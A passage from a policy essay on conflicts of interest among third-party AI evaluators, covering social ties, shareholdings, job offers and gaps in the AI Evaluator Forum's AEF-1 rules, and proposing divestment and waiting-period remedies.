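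The public statement would tell outsiders little about the quality of the work, so officials with the full report would do most of the checking. That may be enough, since in Gujarat the auditors' reports went only to the plant and the regulator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also usefully suggests letting evaluators say publicly where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

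### Friends, shares and future jobs

A developer can also influence evaluators without paying them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies. The two groups share professional and social networks and often agree on which risks matter, so they may overlook the same risks.

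Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced such links among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, who wrote with Trout and Kvist in favour of AI insurance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

Similar ties exist outside the forum's membership. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, leads an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the institute's funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier companies. Brundage said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

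*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, the forum's own standard, don't cover recent jobs at the assessed company, past consulting or pending job offers, and are too lax about friends and colleagues. The rules also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured". The ties don't justify so strong a claim, since METR's staff have found and reported weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. But the gaps he lists are real risks, and outsiders can't see what a friendly evaluator chose not to look for.

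Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial, whatever their incentives. Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of this claim, and the auditors did become more truthful when their incentives changed. But random assignment also broke up relationships between auditors and plants, so the experiment does not show that good incentives would be enough to keep an evaluator impartial when assessing former colleagues.

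Rules on personal ties will affect new evaluators most, because their founders often come straight from AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that such people usually cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. Barring founders from assessing a former employer would reduce the influence of friendships but not of shares, since someone who holds Anthropic stock may gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Shareholders should therefore take no part in assessing any frontier developer until they have sold. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would reduce the influence of job offers, but it would also make it harder for small firms to recruit.
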